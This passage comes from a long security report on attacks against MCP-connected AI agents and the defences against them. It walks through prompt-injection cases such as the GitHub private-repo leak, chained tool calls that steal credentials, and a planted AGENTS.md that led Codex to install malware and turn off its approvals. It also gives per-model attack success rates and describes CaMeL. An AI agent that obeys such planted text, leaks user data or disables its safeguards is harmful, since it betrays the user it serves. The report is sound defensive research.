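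Gupta tested the system on 45 invented requests, 35 unsafe and ten safe. It detected all the unsafe requests and flagged none of the safe ones, while checking only the input schema detected eight of the unsafe requests. The system blocked 29 of the unsafe requests, sent three for review and let three proceed with a warning. Each decision took 0.18 milliseconds on average, though the timer counted only whole milliseconds.

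These results show that the checks work as Gupta designed them. The results provide little evidence about attacks, because most of the unsafe requests openly contradict the contract, for example by naming the wrong tool or leaving out a required field. Two checks depend on self-reported information in the request. A request fails if it declares a stronger side effect than the contract allows, but it passes that check if it declares none.

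None of the 45 cases used to test ToolContractGate includes a changed OpenAPI file, and switching off the hash check made no difference to the results. Gupta examined the check separately and found that it works only at startup. When he edited an approved file while the system was running, the system's decisions stayed the same until he restarted it. The hash covers the operator's stored copy of the file, so it stays the same even if the service behaves differently from its description. ToolContractGate only returns a decision, and the host has to enforce it.

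### Pinning in products and in the protocol by late 2026

Several add-on products pin definitions, according to their own documentation. Trail of Bits' page on its MCP work, *Model Context Protocol*, still offered the wrapper with manual approval of updates in July 2026. Aegis' *MCP Security* describes a policy tool that compares SHA-256 hashes on every call. Another policy tool, Assay, hashes the input schema and the description separately so that a reviewer can see which changed, according to its *ADR 011 Tool Signing*. Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) adds a draft format for signatures that a client can verify offline.

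MCP Hangar is a gateway, a program through which an organisation routes its agents' MCP traffic. Its *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from May, has an administrator approve each new hash. The record rejects pinning each tool automatically on first sight as a security risk. An organisation can choose whether a mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block. By May, the developers had built the code that computes and checks the hashes, and planned to release it in version 1.2.0.

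MCP-Scan has since become Agent Scan, which Snyk maintains. Its main documentation page from May 2026 lists checks for prompt injection and tool poisoning but does not mention pinning. Agent Scan can run in the background at regular intervals, which shortens the time between checks, but these scans don't intercept each message.

These products protect only the people who install them. Their documentation describes what they should do, which is weaker evidence than a test against a server that changes its tool definitions. Cursor, a host, has a related safeguard. Since its fix for MCPoison, it asks for approval again when a project's MCP configuration changes. This covers the command that starts a server, but a host would need a separate check for the definitions that the server later sends.

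A tool definition in the July 2026 MCP specification still has no field for a version number, hash or signature that a client could verify. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two changes that make tool lists easier to cache. Servers should return tools in a consistent order, and must state how long a client may treat a list as fresh. A consistent order also helps a client that hashes the whole list at once, but neither change protects the content of a definition.

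The closest proposal to pinning is SEP-1766, which would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. A common format would help clients and gateways agree on what they had approved. A hostile server could still publish a false hash, so clients would need to compute their own. A companion proposal, SEP-1763, would define standard points where a program can inspect or block MCP messages, and a pinning check could run there. MCP Hangar recorded both proposals as open in May 2026, and WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) described SEP-1763 as still a draft in July, though some production systems already used it.

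Neither proposal was in Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals in late November 2026, and no proposal in it dealt with signing, hashing or pinning tool definitions. Their absence doesn't mean the maintainers rejected the idea. Under the *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, and its author can revive it by finding a sponsor.

In March 2026, Sharif submitted a draft of his design to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. That draft had no responsible area director, the official who would guide it towards becoming a standard. He submitted a second draft in August, but it does not yet fit the current protocol because it negotiates its security settings during MCP's opening handshake, which the protocol's July revision removed.

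## How permitted calls combine into an attack

Pins and signatures check one tool at a time, but an attack can succeed even when every tool passes. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated a theft of private data using only genuine, unchanged tools from the official MCP server of GitHub, the site where many developers store and share code.

A GitHub account can hold both public repositories, which are project folders anyone can read, and private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up an account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories, and connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus. Acting as the attacker, they filed an issue on the game that said the author deserved more recognition and asked for a chapter about the author that drew on the author's other repositories.

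Acting as the user, they then asked the agent to look at the game's open issues. The agent listed them. It then read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the game's public repository, both of which the user's GitHub access allowed. The pull request, which anyone could read, named private projects and gave the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent before it read the private repositories. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users turn on full auto-approval.

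According to Invariant Labs, the GitHub server's code has no flaw, and GitHub cannot solve the problem by changing it. GitHub has partly addressed the problem with a feature, described in August 2025, that scans tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). Other private data, such as a salary, could still get through because it doesn't look like an access token.

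Invariant Labs also claims that the attack affects any agent using this server, whatever the model. The published test used one model and an account created for the test. This shows that the attack can work, but not that every model would follow the instructions in the issue.

### The lethal trifecta

In a short note on the demonstration, Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, called the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta". He explained the idea more fully three weeks later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of the following:

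- access to private data, such as the private repositories
- exposure to untrusted content, such as an issue written by a stranger
- a way to send data out, such as a public pull request

The theft requires access to private data, untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the model, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these should prevent it.

One tool can provide more than one of the three capabilities, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent has them all. An email reader gives access to private data, but it also exposes the model to untrusted content, since anyone can send the user an email. An agent can also send data out in many ways. A tool that loads an image from a web address can send stolen text in that address, and a link can do the same when the user clicks it. A user who connects only the GitHub server gives the agent all three capabilities.

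The trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data, but an agent that lacks one of them can still do other damage. If it can delete files, for example, untrusted content alone may be enough to make it delete the wrong ones. An attack can also fail when all three conditions are present, because the model may not follow the attacker's instructions.

### An attack with no malicious server

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues described a general version of this attack, the parasitic toolchain attack, in a paper they later revised for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Injected instructions make the agent call legitimate tools in a harmful sequence. They focus on the theft of private data, which they call MCP Unintended Privacy Disclosure.

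The threat model, or the assumptions about what an attacker can do, is deliberately modest. Every server is honest, and the attacker can only plant text and receive the stolen data. The attack reaches only what the user's own host could reach.

Earlier studies mostly assumed that the user had installed a malicious server, or looked at prompt injection against one server at a time. With only one server, the attacker can do only what that server can do. A hostile web page cannot make a page fetcher open a private file, because the fetcher has no function for that. If the same agent also has a file reader, the page can get the model to open the file with that tool.

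Zhao and colleagues' claim that the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the victim's files or MCP setup is only partly true. In their example, the attacker asks for a settings file that has the same name on many computers, and assumes the agent can send email. In their experiments, they wrote the instructions for tools they had installed themselves. A real attacker would have to guess which files and tools the victim has, although the model makes this easier, because the attacker can describe a goal in ordinary language and the model will look through its tools for one that fits.

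The attack has three phases. We can trace them in the earlier example, where the user asks an agent to look up a conference deadline, check it against travel notes and email the answer to a colleague.

1. Ingestion: The model calls the web fetcher, which returns the conference page with the attacker's instructions in it. The call is legitimate because the user asked for this information and lets the fetcher retrieve public pages.
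2. Collection: The model follows the instructions and calls the file reader to open the MCP settings file, which often contains credentials. The call is legitimate because the user lets the tool read files on the computer. The user had the travel notes in mind, but the permission covers other files too.
3. Disclosure: The model calls the email tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the contents of the settings file as the body. The call is legitimate because the user lets the tool send email from their account to any address.

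The agent can then finish the real task, so the colleague gets the deadline and the user sees nothing unusual.

In this example, the user wanted the agent to fetch a page, read a file and send an email, in that order. A log of tool names would show only one extra read and one extra email. The attack is visible in the arguments, which name the wrong file and the wrong recipient. Zhao and colleagues' example is easier to spot because the user asks only for recent social media posts about a conference, so the agent has no reason to open a file or send an email.

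A reviewer who tested each tool alone would probably approve all three. The fetcher cannot open private files, the file reader returns text only to the user's own agent, and the email tool sends what the agent gives it. The stolen file passes from the file reader to the email tool through the model's context, which is outside all three tools.

Reviewing every combination of tools isn't practical, because an agent with 30 tools has 24,360 possible sequences of three different tools. Zhao and colleagues instead sort tools by the phases of an attack they can serve, which reduces the question to whether an agent has at least one tool for each phase.

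### Two root causes

Zhao and colleagues trace the attack to two weaknesses. One is that the context and the tools are not isolated from each other, so a stranger's web page can influence which file the agent opens.

The second is that nothing enforces least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current task requires. The example task needed one file and one recipient, but the file reader could open many files and the email tool could send messages to anyone.

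Fixing either weakness would stop or limit the attack. If the web page could supply a date but could not influence the choice of tools, files or recipients, the attack would end after the first phase. If the file reader could open only the travel notes and the email tool could write only to the colleague, the model might still follow the page's instructions, but at worst the colleague would receive the travel notes.

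Neither fix is simple. Users describe tasks in ordinary language just before the agent starts work, so someone would have to translate each request into permissions. Retrieved text also has to affect later calls to some extent. The deadline on the web page has to go into the email, and an agent that fixes bugs has to act on what strangers write in issues. For that kind of work, it is hard to separate information from instructions.

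### How much of this is MCP's fault

Zhao and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between MCP and older security assumptions, not to flaws in language models. Willison attributes more of it to the models, which cannot reliably weigh an instruction according to its source.

The history supports Willison's view. He lists reports of such attacks on ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard in November 2023 and Slack in August 2024, all before the release of MCP. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, he also records a 2025 test of Google's code editor Antigravity by the security company PromptArmor. A web page with instructions in tiny type led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's project and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

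Some of Zhao and colleagues' evidence supports the same conclusion. They cite research on agents in general that also recommends isolating untrusted text from later actions. In their own trials, the attack's success depended mainly on the model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the models are not at fault.

MCP made the problem harder to fix. In the older cases, the vendor controlled the whole product and could usually block the route by which data left. With MCP, users combine tools from different developers, and the developer of an email server cannot know whether a user has also connected a web fetcher.

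The first root cause therefore seems to apply to any agent that mixes data and instructions in one context. Responsibility for the second is more widely shared. Zhao and colleagues say that MCP has no mechanism for fine-grained limits on calls, but hosts and servers can set their own. For example, a file server could restrict access to one folder without any change to the protocol.

### Starting from a tool definition

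An attacker who controls a server can skip the ingestion phase. Tool definitions are already in the model's context when the user types a request, so a hostile description can contain instructions to make the same file and email calls, and the agent doesn't have to fetch a web page.

The disadvantage for the attacker is that someone has to install the server. Zhao and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, but mcp-runcommand-server had hundreds of installs when its developer released the hostile version.

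Invariant Labs suspected that models give more weight to instructions in a tool's definition than to those in its results. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran each attack in *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit of attacks on MCP agents, ten times. A poisoned web page worked in eight runs, and so did a tool description that changed how the agent used a different tool. Instructions in a tool's result worked in nine. These figures don't support the suspicion, but the attacks had different goals and ten runs are too few to reveal a modest difference.

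Guo and colleagues also tested an attack in which two tools cooperate. They describe the idea with one tool that defines a variable for storing an access key and another that reads the variable, neither of which is harmful alone. The example they tested was different:

1. The first tool adds two numbers. It can also read sensitive files and save their contents in a field called "sidenote", much like the adding tool in Invariant Labs' Cursor test.
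2. The second tool divides two numbers. Its code accepts a sidenote too, but its description mentions only division.
3. When the agent uses the division tool, the model works out from the adding tool what a sidenote is for, and passes the sensitive data to the division tool.

The division tool's description looks harmless when read alone, but the adding tool is malicious on its own, so the experiment doesn't show two harmless tools becoming harmful together. The attack worked in three of ten runs, the lowest success rate that Guo and colleagues report for any attack. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

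In a related test, the agent was asked to write a new subtraction tool while the malicious adding tool was in its context. In seven of ten runs, the new tool copied the adding tool's design, including the part that leaks data. Removing the original server would not remove the new tool.

A tool definition that changes after approval, known as a rug pull, can start the same kind of chain. The rug pull that Guo and colleagues tested worked in eight of ten runs.

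Such a change can also complete the lethal trifecta. An agent that can only read private files, send email and convert time zones appears to have no exposure to untrusted content, because it never reads anything written by a stranger. If the operator of the time zone tool later turns hostile, the tool's new description is untrusted content, and it can include an instruction to email a private file to an outside address. Someone who checked this agent for the trifecta at installation would have found it safe, but would need to check again after every change.

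### Running commands and writing files

Zhao and colleagues outline two variants that do more than steal data, but they give no success rates and leave studying the variants to future work. Both variants begin with a message in a shared chat channel, which the model reads when the user asks for the channel's history.

In the first variant, the agent also has a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. The message leads the model to run a command that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. If the host runs calls automatically, the user sees no approval prompt. A command tool can also be used to steal data, and it can serve all three phases by itself because it can fetch a web page, read a file and send the contents elsewhere.

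In the second variant, the agent has a tool that can write files. The message leads the model to add a line to a file that the computer runs whenever the user opens a new terminal window. That line downloads and runs the attacker's program, so the attack continues after the conversation with the agent ends.

Neither variant needs access to private data or a separate tool for sending data out, so an agent that lacks the full trifecta can still be vulnerable to both.

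Writing a file may also attract less attention than running a command. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the agent needed the user's confirmation to delete a file or run code, but not to read, copy or modify files. This is a weak safeguard if the agent can write to a start-up file, because the user gets no prompt for the write and the computer later runs the command in that file without involving the host.

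### A planted file that registers a server

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described injected instructions meant to add a new server to an agent. The security company found them in a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents project instructions, such as how to run tests. This file targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and looked like ordinary engineering notes.

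*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a file with instructions near the end for Codex to add a "project tools" server to its own settings. Codex starts the servers listed in its settings whenever it launches, and the command for this one installed function-color, a known malicious npm package. The file also included instructions for Codex to start a second session with its approval prompts and isolation switched off.

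Forever Security says its software stopped the installation on the customer's computer before any malicious code ran. When the company tested the file, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opens a calculator (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file's length and dull tone seem to matter, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

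The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The file contained instructions to change the agent's settings so that requests meant for Anthropic went to a server the researchers controlled. Those requests contain the user's login token. The attack worked about half the time. Markovic reports that the researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

Forever Security showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but nobody knows whether the customer's file got there that way. For the attack to work, the user also has to start the agent in that folder. Codex follows the file only in a trusted folder, and a folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but David could not check this independently.

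In this attack, a chain of calls changes the agent's set of tools by adding a server the user never chose. An agent that edits its settings file directly can bypass the dialog a host would show for a normal installation. The settings apply to the whole computer, so Codex would start the server in every later session, even in unrelated projects or after someone deleted AGENTS.md.

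## How many tools can be chained and how often chains succeed

A parasitic toolchain attack needs tools that bring in outside text, read private data, and send data out. Zhao and colleagues counted how many public MCP tools can do each of these, then tested how often agents with such tools carry out a planted attack. Suitable tools are easy to find. Attack success rates range from zero to over 80%, depending on the model and on how the attacker presents the instructions.

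### How MCP-SEC finds usable tools

The count comes from MCP-SEC, an analysis program with three stages, the first of which collects tool definitions. Zhao and colleagues gathered 12,700 servers from two public directories, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and a list on GitHub. Most needed compiling or other manual set-up, so the researchers kept only the 2,191 that start with `npx` or `uvx`, two commands that download and run a ready-made package. MCP-SEC connected to 1,360 of these, requested each server's tool list, and stored the name, description and input schema of 12,230 tools, about nine per server.

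In the second stage, GPT-4o and human reviewers labeled the tools that could do any of the three jobs as ingestion, private-data or network tools. Private data covers local files and records such as contacts or chat history, and a network tool must be able to send any text to an outside destination. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. In the third stage, the researchers tried the tools in a live host, and a model read the agent's logs to identify unsafe calls. That confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the original 12,230, on 370 servers (27.2%). Of the confirmed tools, 487 can ingest outside text, 406 can read private data and 190 can send data out, with a few tools counted more than once because they have multiple capabilities. The attack uses tools that work as intended, so a confirmed tool isn't necessarily faulty.

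The drop from 5,666 to 1,062 may have occurred because some descriptions overstate what the tool does, or because some tools failed the live test for practical reasons, such as needing a paid account or a running database. If many tools failed for practical reasons, 8.7% is too low for these servers.

The figure may not hold for MCP as a whole. The 1,360 servers are only 11% of those collected, and the selection favours packages that install easily on the user's own machine. Remote servers run by companies are largely missing. The number of servers has also grown since the researchers collected this sample in 2025. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites registries that list over 21,000 publicly reachable servers.

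### Why some sources still say 46%

An early version of the preprint, titled *Mind Your Server*, stopped after the second stage. It counted all 5,666 flagged tools as exploitable, which is where the widely quoted 46% comes from, and found at least one such tool on 1,067 servers, or 78.5%. (The 1,067 servers in the early version are easy to confuse with the 1,062 tools in the final one.)

The early version describes the labelling differently but arrives at the same 5,666 tools. Three models, DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each judged every tool, and a label counted only if all three agreed. This protects against one model misreading a description, but not against a description that is wrong, because all three models read the same text and none of them ran the tool.

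The two versions differ most on how many servers could support a complete attack alone. In the early version, 93 servers had tools for all three jobs. In the final version, the three groups of servers add up to 379, but there are only 370 servers in total, so at most nine can have more than one confirmed capability. On these figures, an attacker will usually need tools from two or three servers that the user has connected to the same agent.

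### Ten servers drawn at random

The final counts allow a rough estimate of how often a set of servers covers all three jobs. Zhao and colleagues confirmed ingestion tools on 128 of the 1,360 servers, private-data tools on 155 and network tools on 96. The estimate assumes that someone picks ten servers at random, and it treats the three groups as disjoint, which is nearly true.

The chance that none of the ten has an ingestion tool is (1 − 128/1,360)¹⁰, or about 0.372. The chance of missing every private-data server is 0.298, and for network servers it is 0.481. Simply adding these would double-count the draws that miss two groups at once. The three pairs have probabilities of 0.097, 0.165 and 0.130, and the chance of missing all three groups is 0.038. The standard correction gives:

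Chance of covering all three jobs = 1 − (0.372 + 0.298 + 0.481) + (0.097 + 0.165 + 0.130) − 0.038 ≈ 0.20

So about one in five random sets of ten servers would have everything the attack needs. The same calculation gives 3% for sets of five and 59% for sets of twenty. With the early version's counts, ten random servers would cover all three jobs at least 94% of the time, so the live test lowers the estimate considerably.

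Real users pick servers that work together, such as one for search, one for files and one for email, rather than choosing at random. Three well-chosen servers can have capabilities that ten random ones usually lack. In the early version's labels, which come from descriptions alone, a server's capabilities depend strongly on its purpose. Of the 152 information retrieval servers, 89% could ingest outside text. Of the 54 communication and email servers, 63% could read private data and 78% could send data out. The calculation also ignores the built-in tools that many hosts have for reading files or running commands.

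Other users are safer than the calculation suggests. Someone who connects ten servers to query in-house databases may have no tool that reads text written by outsiders. The estimate also covers only whether the tools are present, and an attacker still has to plant text where one of them will fetch it.

### Chains within a single server

In a larger study, *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (November 2026) analysed the source code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools and found many chains within single servers. Their program, SCAN-MCP, extracts the code behind each tool and works out which tools could pass data to others, for example because one writes a file that another reads. A language model proposes the links, and fixed rules remove those that don't fit the code's structure or data types.

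One example is a server with a tool that runs commands and a tool that writes files. The command tool blocks dangerous commands, but checks only the text of the command. An attacker can use the file tool to write a forbidden command into a script, then run the script with the command tool. Neither tool calls the other, so an ordinary code scanner would not detect a connection between them.

SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. In a sample of 100 servers, analysts reproduced 19 of 20 chain reports in an isolated environment, compared with 105 of 130 reports about single tools. When they tried the final tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains without the earlier steps, the harmful effect never occurred, which is good evidence that these flaws depend on the combination of tools.

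Twenty reports is a small sample, though, so the true share of correct chain reports could be as low as about 75%. The total of 8,422 also can't be converted into a share of vulnerable servers, because one server can produce many reports.

These results don't contradict the small overlap in Zhao and colleagues' final counts, because SCAN-MCP counts any harmful combination, including ones that delete files or run commands, while MCP-SEC searches only for the three steps of a data theft. Zha and colleagues also assume an attacker who can call the tools through ordinary prompts or requests. Their analysts triggered the chains themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would trigger them after reading planted text.

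### Ten chains in Cursor

Zhao and colleagues ran ten chains built from real tools, ten times each, in Cursor with auto-approval switched on. Nine chains worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded.

Nine of the ten chains worked at least once, so most of these combinations can be exploited. The overall success rate of 36% is closer to what an attacker could expect from a single attempt. The nine working chains succeeded 40% of the time on average. The chain that never worked isn't necessarily safe, because a chain with a true success rate of 25% would still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

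A 36% success rate is enough for many attackers, because planting text on a public page takes little effort and many agents may read it. If one user's agent read the page three times, with an independent 36% chance of success each time, the attack would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chains of related tools succeeded more often than chains of unrelated ones, probably because a model picks its next call to fit the task so far. An instruction to look up something else in a software project resembles ordinary work if the agent is already reading comments on that project. An agent browsing a music catalogue is more likely to ignore an instruction to open the user's private files, because that has little to do with its task. Users tend to connect related tools, so the easier chains may also be more common.

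Auto-approval strongly affects these results because nobody could refuse a call, so the trials measure whether the model complied and the tools worked. The results apply most directly to people who let calls run automatically, a sizeable minority according to Anthropic figures cited by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues also cite a reported flaw in OpenAI's Codex app as evidence that attackers can sometimes bypass confirmation.

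The trials also favour the attacker because the researchers knew which tools were installed. On a real web page, the planted text may be surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which injected instructions still succeeded when they made up only a small part of what the model read. Their attack could plausibly succeed under those conditions too, but the earlier work didn't test it directly.

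### Differences between models in 2025

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack in five client applications, with seven model settings and three prompt styles. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually carried out the attack. The other settings were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cursor's Auto mode, which picks a model for the user.

These models all date from late 2024 to September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026. But they show that the same tools can be dangerous with one model and much safer with another. Switching to a cheaper model could therefore increase the risk, even if the tools and permissions stay the same.

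Resisting every attempt in one experiment doesn't make a model immune. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse in a much larger test the following year.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models in 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested whether the framework around the model makes a difference. A framework is a library that developers use to build agents, and it passes tool definitions from the server to the model. The researchers tested eleven frameworks, plus direct use of OpenAI's programming interface for comparison, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. They ran all 9,720 combinations in July 2026.

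The researchers connected each agent to two servers. One was legitimate and offered three file tools and two web request tools. The other belonged to the attacker and usually had hidden instructions in its tool definitions. The user made a harmless request, and the researchers checked whether the agent acted on the attacker's instructions. They also planted a secret in the agent's files and ran a web server that recorded anything sent to it.

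This is mainly a test of tool poisoning, but in many scenarios the poisoned definition starts a chain through the honest server's tools.

The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. This is often a weaker kind of success than theft:

- In 1,371 runs, the agent made a call that served the attacker, but nothing reached the recording server.
- In 487 runs, a request reached the recording server without the secret.
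- In 255 runs, the secret itself arrived.

Only the honest server's web tools could reach the recording server, so the 255 runs are the clearest examples of a completed chain, in which the agent obtained private data and sent it out through a legitimate tool. They make up 2.8% of the scored runs. The real risk of theft is probably higher, because in 1,067 other runs the agent called one of the attacker's own tools with the attacker's address. Those tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker's tool would have kept or forwarded any data it received.

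The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Successful attacks / scored runs | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
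| DeepSeek V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models resisted the attacks much better than older ones, but Mistral Large 3 followed the attacker's instructions in 43.7% of runs, about twice the rate of Mistral Large 2. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model described the attacker's text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

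Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attack in Zhao and colleagues' test but failed in 14.5% of runs in Shaikh and Montaruli's. DeepSeek R1 usually failed in the first test but had one of the lowest failure rates in the second. The studies used different attacks, which may explain some of these changes. DeepSeek R1 may also have been bad at using tools in the second set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so a model's low failure rate could mean that it was cautious or that it did not use the tools at all.

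Many of the scenarios also come from published research, so a model may have seen similar attacks in training. Its low rate might not hold against new ones.

### What the frameworks did

None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions or compared them with earlier versions. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, close enough that the differences could easily be due to chance.

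The other three frameworks differed because of how they handle tools. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios and lowered its rate to 16.6%. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model issued. The model still issued the harmful calls, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice. In smolagents, where the model writes code to use its tools, the rate rose to 34.4%.

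The researchers also built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine recommended another tool on the same server, which is normal, but many attacks are worded the same way. The scanner missed instructions in other languages, instructions phrased as policy, and attacks that didn't use the description.

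Shaikh and Montaruli reported related problems to four organisations in five disclosures, and they rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server provides it. The maintainers of MCP's development kit wrote that protection against rug pulls comes from "host-side review of tool calls". Microsoft and deepset, the company behind Haystack, treat a connected MCP server as one the user has chosen to trust.

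A reasonable argument for this position is that a library can't judge whether an unfamiliar instruction is legitimate. But the position leaves the user's approval and the model as the main protections, and auto-approval leaves only the model.

### Attacks that adapt or arrive in pieces

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested attacks that change from one attempt to the next. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software. The agents used simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and the attacker could write only in places like an email or a customer note. A second model wrote new attack text for each scenario and had up to five attempts, with feedback on what had failed.

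The benchmark includes 50 scenarios in which text planted in one service is meant to trigger a harmful action in another. These attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 34 of the 50 scenarios (68%). On the main set of 215 scenarios, attack success rates ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Haiku 4.5's attack success rate was 79.5% on the main set, compared with 12.5% in the cross-framework study. Part of the gap comes from how Dingeto and Leeney tested the attacks. They selected scenarios using Haiku, counted partial successes, and gave the attacker several attempts, so they describe their rates as upper bounds. Their attacks were also subtler. In one, the user asks the agent to email a summary to the account's owner without giving an address, and a planted note supplies a false one. The agent needs an address to complete the task, and the note appears to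 provide it.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the request was precise. Two other types of attack tried to make the agent exceed an explicit limit, such as an instruction to update only one field. They succeeded at most 2% of the time with any model tested.

An attacker can also split the instructions into parts. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (October 2026) tested this with skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of tasks. Skills are not MCP tools, but an agent can similarly combine several from different sources. When one skill openly stated the attacker's goal, the attack succeeded in 3.5% of attempts with both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Putting all the steps in a single skill raised the rate to 17.4% for GPT-5.4 and 10.4% for DeepSeek. Spreading the steps across a chain of skills raised it to 84.3% and 75.7%, respectively.

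The attacker in this experiment controls several skills, which is harder than planting one message. *ChainWatch* (2026) cites a similar result for MCP, where attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded more than 90% of the time when they consisted of tool calls that each looked harmless. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that newer models are still vulnerable.

Tests that put the whole instruction in one place may therefore make a model look safer than it is. Most of the cross-framework scenarios do this, and all of them consist of a single user request. Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4% is the best of the 18 models, but it does not show how Fable 5 would respond to an attack split into several pieces, none of which states the goal.

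## Limiting what a chain of calls can do

Even the best of the 18 models in the July 2026 tests carried out a few attacks. Some defences therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and try to limit what the resulting calls can do together.

### A planner that never reads the web page

The oldest of these designs, from Willison's (2023) *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, predates MCP by nineteen months. It divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores each result under a placeholder name.

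With the three tools from the earlier example, the conference task would go as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the conference page. The controller fetches it and stores it as A.
2. The privileged model asks for the deadline in A. The quarantined model reads the page, and the controller stores its answer as B.
3. The controller reads the travel notes and stores them as C. The quarantined model compares B with C, and the controller stores the result as D.
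4. The privileged model asks the controller to email D to the colleague. The controller inserts the text and sends the message.

If the page contains instructions to read a settings file and email it to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow them, but it can only write text. The privileged model receives only the placeholder names, so the instructions never reach a model that can open the file. The controller may pass an answer from the quarantined model to the privileged model only if it can check the answer completely, for example when the answer must be one of five categories.

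Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes software much harder to build, and one mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model defeats it. It also assumes the user's own request is safe, which is wrong if someone has tricked the user into pasting in hostile text.

### CaMeL

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL, along with a flaw they had found in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then makes exactly the calls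 the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, it checks these records against a policy. For example, the policy might always let the agent read the latest email, but let it send email only to trusted recipients. An address taken from an untrusted email is also untrusted, so the interpreter stops and asks the user before sending anything to it.

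CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated applications such as email and banking. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the type it was designed to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the model read and wrote about 2.8 times as much text.

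The CaMeL paper shows that the system can still leak information indirectly. If a program fetches a certain web page only when a private file contains a certain word, the page's owner can learn from the request that the file contains that word, even though the program copies nothing from the file. Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this.

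### Six design patterns

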